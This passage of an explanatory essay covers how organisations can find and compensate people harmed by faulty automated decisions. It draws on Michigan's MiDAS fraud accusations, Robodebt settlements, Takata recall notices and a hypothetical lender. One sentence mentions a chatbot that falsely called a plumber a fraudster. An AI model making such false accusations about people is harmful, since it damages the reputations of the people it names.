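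Public registers and other companies can also help find people. German residents have to register their address with the local authority, and a company can generally pay to find out someone's current address. In Virginia, the toll road operator emailed about 37,000 customers whose cars had dangerous Takata airbags. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that recall completion rates were eight to ten times higher than with other methods. A lender could ask a credit bureau for newer addresses, though sharing the data would need a legal basis.

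Chatbot companies can notify people more easily than lenders can, because many of their users come back. A chatbot could show a warning when the user next logs in, just as some new cars display recall notices on the dashboard screen when the driver starts the car. This works only for users with accounts, and it wouldn't reach someone like the plumber whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

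People can also miss out on compensation after they are notified, if they have to file a claim. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system called MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment benefit fraud. MiDAS applied programmed rules and didn't use machine learning. Its error rate reached 93%, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

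The state repaid some of the money, and in 2022 it agreed to a further $20 million settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) gives the number of people at each stage:

| Stage | People | Share of those accused |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accused | About 40,000 | 100% |
| Identified as eligible for the settlement | 8,205 | 21% |
| Filed a claim | 3,206 | 8% |

Most of the people who dropped out did so because of a legal deadline. The plaintiffs had sued in September 2015, and Michigan law generally allowed only six months to notify the state of such a claim. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six months started when the state first took a person's money, so the case could cover only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. Better contact details would not have helped the other 31,800 or so, although some of them may never have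 had any money taken.

The remaining 4,999 were eligible but didn't claim. The state and the plaintiffs' lawyers had already compiled a list of eligible people and how much each had lost, and the administrator mailed a notice to every known member of the group. But according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), people on the list still had to submit a registration form and then a claim form. They could see the losses on the list only after they registered.

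It's unclear how many of the 4,999 never got the notice and how many ignored it. Better addresses would help only the first group, and simpler forms only the second.

### Paying automatically or requiring a claim

About 39% of the eligible people in Michigan filed claims, which is high for a US class action. *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 FTC study of 149 settlements, found a median claims rate of 9% where people had to file a claim. The average, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4%. Michigan's rate was probably higher because the payments were often in the thousands of dollars and people remembered that the state had seized their wages.

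The table shows what these rates would mean for the lender if the people who claimed had average losses. The last row assumes that the lender pays automatically and one payment in five fails.

| Method | People paid | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form, 4% respond | 180 | 0.36 million euros |
| Claim form, 9% respond | 405 | 0.81 million euros |
| Claim form, 39% respond | About 1,760 | 3.5 million euros |
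| Automatic payment | 3,600 | 7.2 million euros |

Even if the lender's look-back finds every victim, most of them might still receive no compensation. Requiring a claim form could leave more of them unpaid than deleting a third of the records would.

In the Ally car loan case, too, fewer than half of the borrowers who had to return a form did so, although some of the others weren't eligible.

Requiring a claim is reasonable in some cases. The company may not know who suffered a loss or how large it was, and it may need to check that it is paying the right person, since a cheque sent to an old address could end up with a stranger. In Michigan, the state's records showed how much money it had taken but not whether someone had lost their home as a result, so it made sense to ask for evidence of hardship.

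A better approach is to pay automatically whatever the records support and require a claim only for the rest. Michigan could have sent each person on the list a payment for the recorded loss and used the forms only for hardship awards and for people missing from the list. The lender could do the same if it kept the bank account number each applicant gave for receiving the loan. People often keep the same account when they move. But storing account numbers makes a leak more dangerous, so a separate custodian should hold them along with the names.

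Automatic payment is harder for Equifax because its records don't show who lost money. If 4% of the four million people in its settlement claimed a share, each claimant would get $625 before fees and costs, and the other 3.84 million would get nothing.

### Robodebt's two payment tracks

Compensation for Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a payment system can offer both a quick fixed sum and a slower individual assessment. In 2022, a first settlement paid out about A$112 million, on top of refunds the government had worked out from its own records. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

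| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment date | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |
| Records probably needed | Proof of eligibility, mostly from the agency's files | Evidence of what the debt did to that person |
| Most suitable for | People with smaller losses or little evidence | People with large losses and good evidence |

The last two rows are inferences from how such schemes usually work. An individual assessment might use evidence such as medical records or an employer's letter about lost work. Robodebt debts date from 2015 to 2019, so some of that evidence will be about 13 years old when the first of these payments arrive. People who suffered most but kept few documents may have to settle for the fixed sum.

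Offering a choice also saves money, since the administrator doesn't have to examine every case. The settlement allows up to A$60 million for running the scheme, or about 13 cents for each dollar of compensation. Gordon Legal, the law firm that represented the victims, assesses the claims.

People had to register for either track. In November 2025 Services Australia notified eligible people by post, email, text message or their online government account, depending on how each person had chosen to receive letters. It was in a much better position to reach people than the lender, because many of them still deal with the agency. But registration closed in March 2026, with late registration until 15 May, before the court had approved the settlement, so anyone who waited for final approval was too late to register.

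The lender could offer its victims 2,000 euros each without asking for documents, and let those who lost more apply for an individual assessment. Some people would get more than they had lost. To limit this, the lender could base each payment on the size and term of the loan requested, which are already in its log.

### Notices that look like fraud

An unexpected email offering 2,000 euros and asking for bank details looks like a scam. During the Takata recall, car owners told researchers they had the same suspicion about recall letters for airbags that could explode and spray metal into the car. Some had fallen for credit scams before, and others thought a mass mailing must be trying to sell them something.

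Who sends a notice affects whether people act on it. According to NHTSA, letters from state motor vehicle departments led to repair rates for recalled vehicles two to three times higher than manufacturers' notices alone. NHTSA credits owners' trust in those departments, though part of the effect may come from sending another letter. A lender could ask the financial regulator to send the notice, or at least to confirm on its own website that the notice is genuine.

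The lender can also include the decision reference from the original refusal letter, which an ordinary scammer wouldn't know. Criminals may have the references if the lender's records have leaked, so the lender shouldn't rely on them alone. It also shouldn't ask people to enter bank details through an emailed link. Instead, it should tell them to type in its usual web address or call a number they can check independently.

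The wording of the notice also matters. Many owners of cars with Takata airbags thought the airbag might just fail to inflate, and researchers found that words such as "kill" and "explode" worked better than "defective". For a lender, "We wrongly refused your loan and owe you 2,000 euros" is much clearer than "an issue may have affected the processing of your application", which its lawyers might prefer. Where many customers speak another language, the notice should be in that language too.

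One letter is rarely enough to notify people. In the Takata airbag recall, car owners who had received several notices often couldn't remember any of them, and NHTSA found that repeated contact through different channels worked much better than a single letter. The lender should record which messages bounced and which payments failed so it can try another address.

### People who have died and unclaimed money

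Some victims die before the money arrives, especially when the fault took decades to discover. The families of postmasters who used Capture can apply for compensation, but they may not know that their relative used it. A company running a look-back should therefore check for deaths before it sends letters, and try to contact the heirs of anyone who has died. Proving a right to inherit can cost more than a small payment, so for small sums the company could accept a simple declaration from the closest relative, at the risk of occasionally paying the wrong person.

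The rules also have to set out what happens to unclaimed money. In Michigan, the claimants first received payments for their losses. The parties then split the rest of that part of the fund equally among the claimants, who each got $1,139, or about $3.7 million in total, according to MIRS. Splitting the money this way kept it from going to the state, and it was reasonable because many victims had suffered harm beyond the seizures.

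The same rule would work badly in the lender's case. If 1,760 people claimed and shared the full 9 million euros, each would get about 5,100 euros for an average loss of 2,000, while the other 2,740 victims would get nothing. But if the lender paid only the claimants' losses and kept the remaining 5.5 million euros, it would profit from sending notices that people were unlikely to read.

It would be fairer to put the leftover money in a separate account and keep searching for the unpaid victims. Late claimants could draw on it until the limitation period ends, which in Germany could be ten years after the refusal. Any remaining money could then go to a public fund or a consumer charity. The lender would have to keep the list of unpaid victims for the same ten years, even if it had already deleted their inputs.
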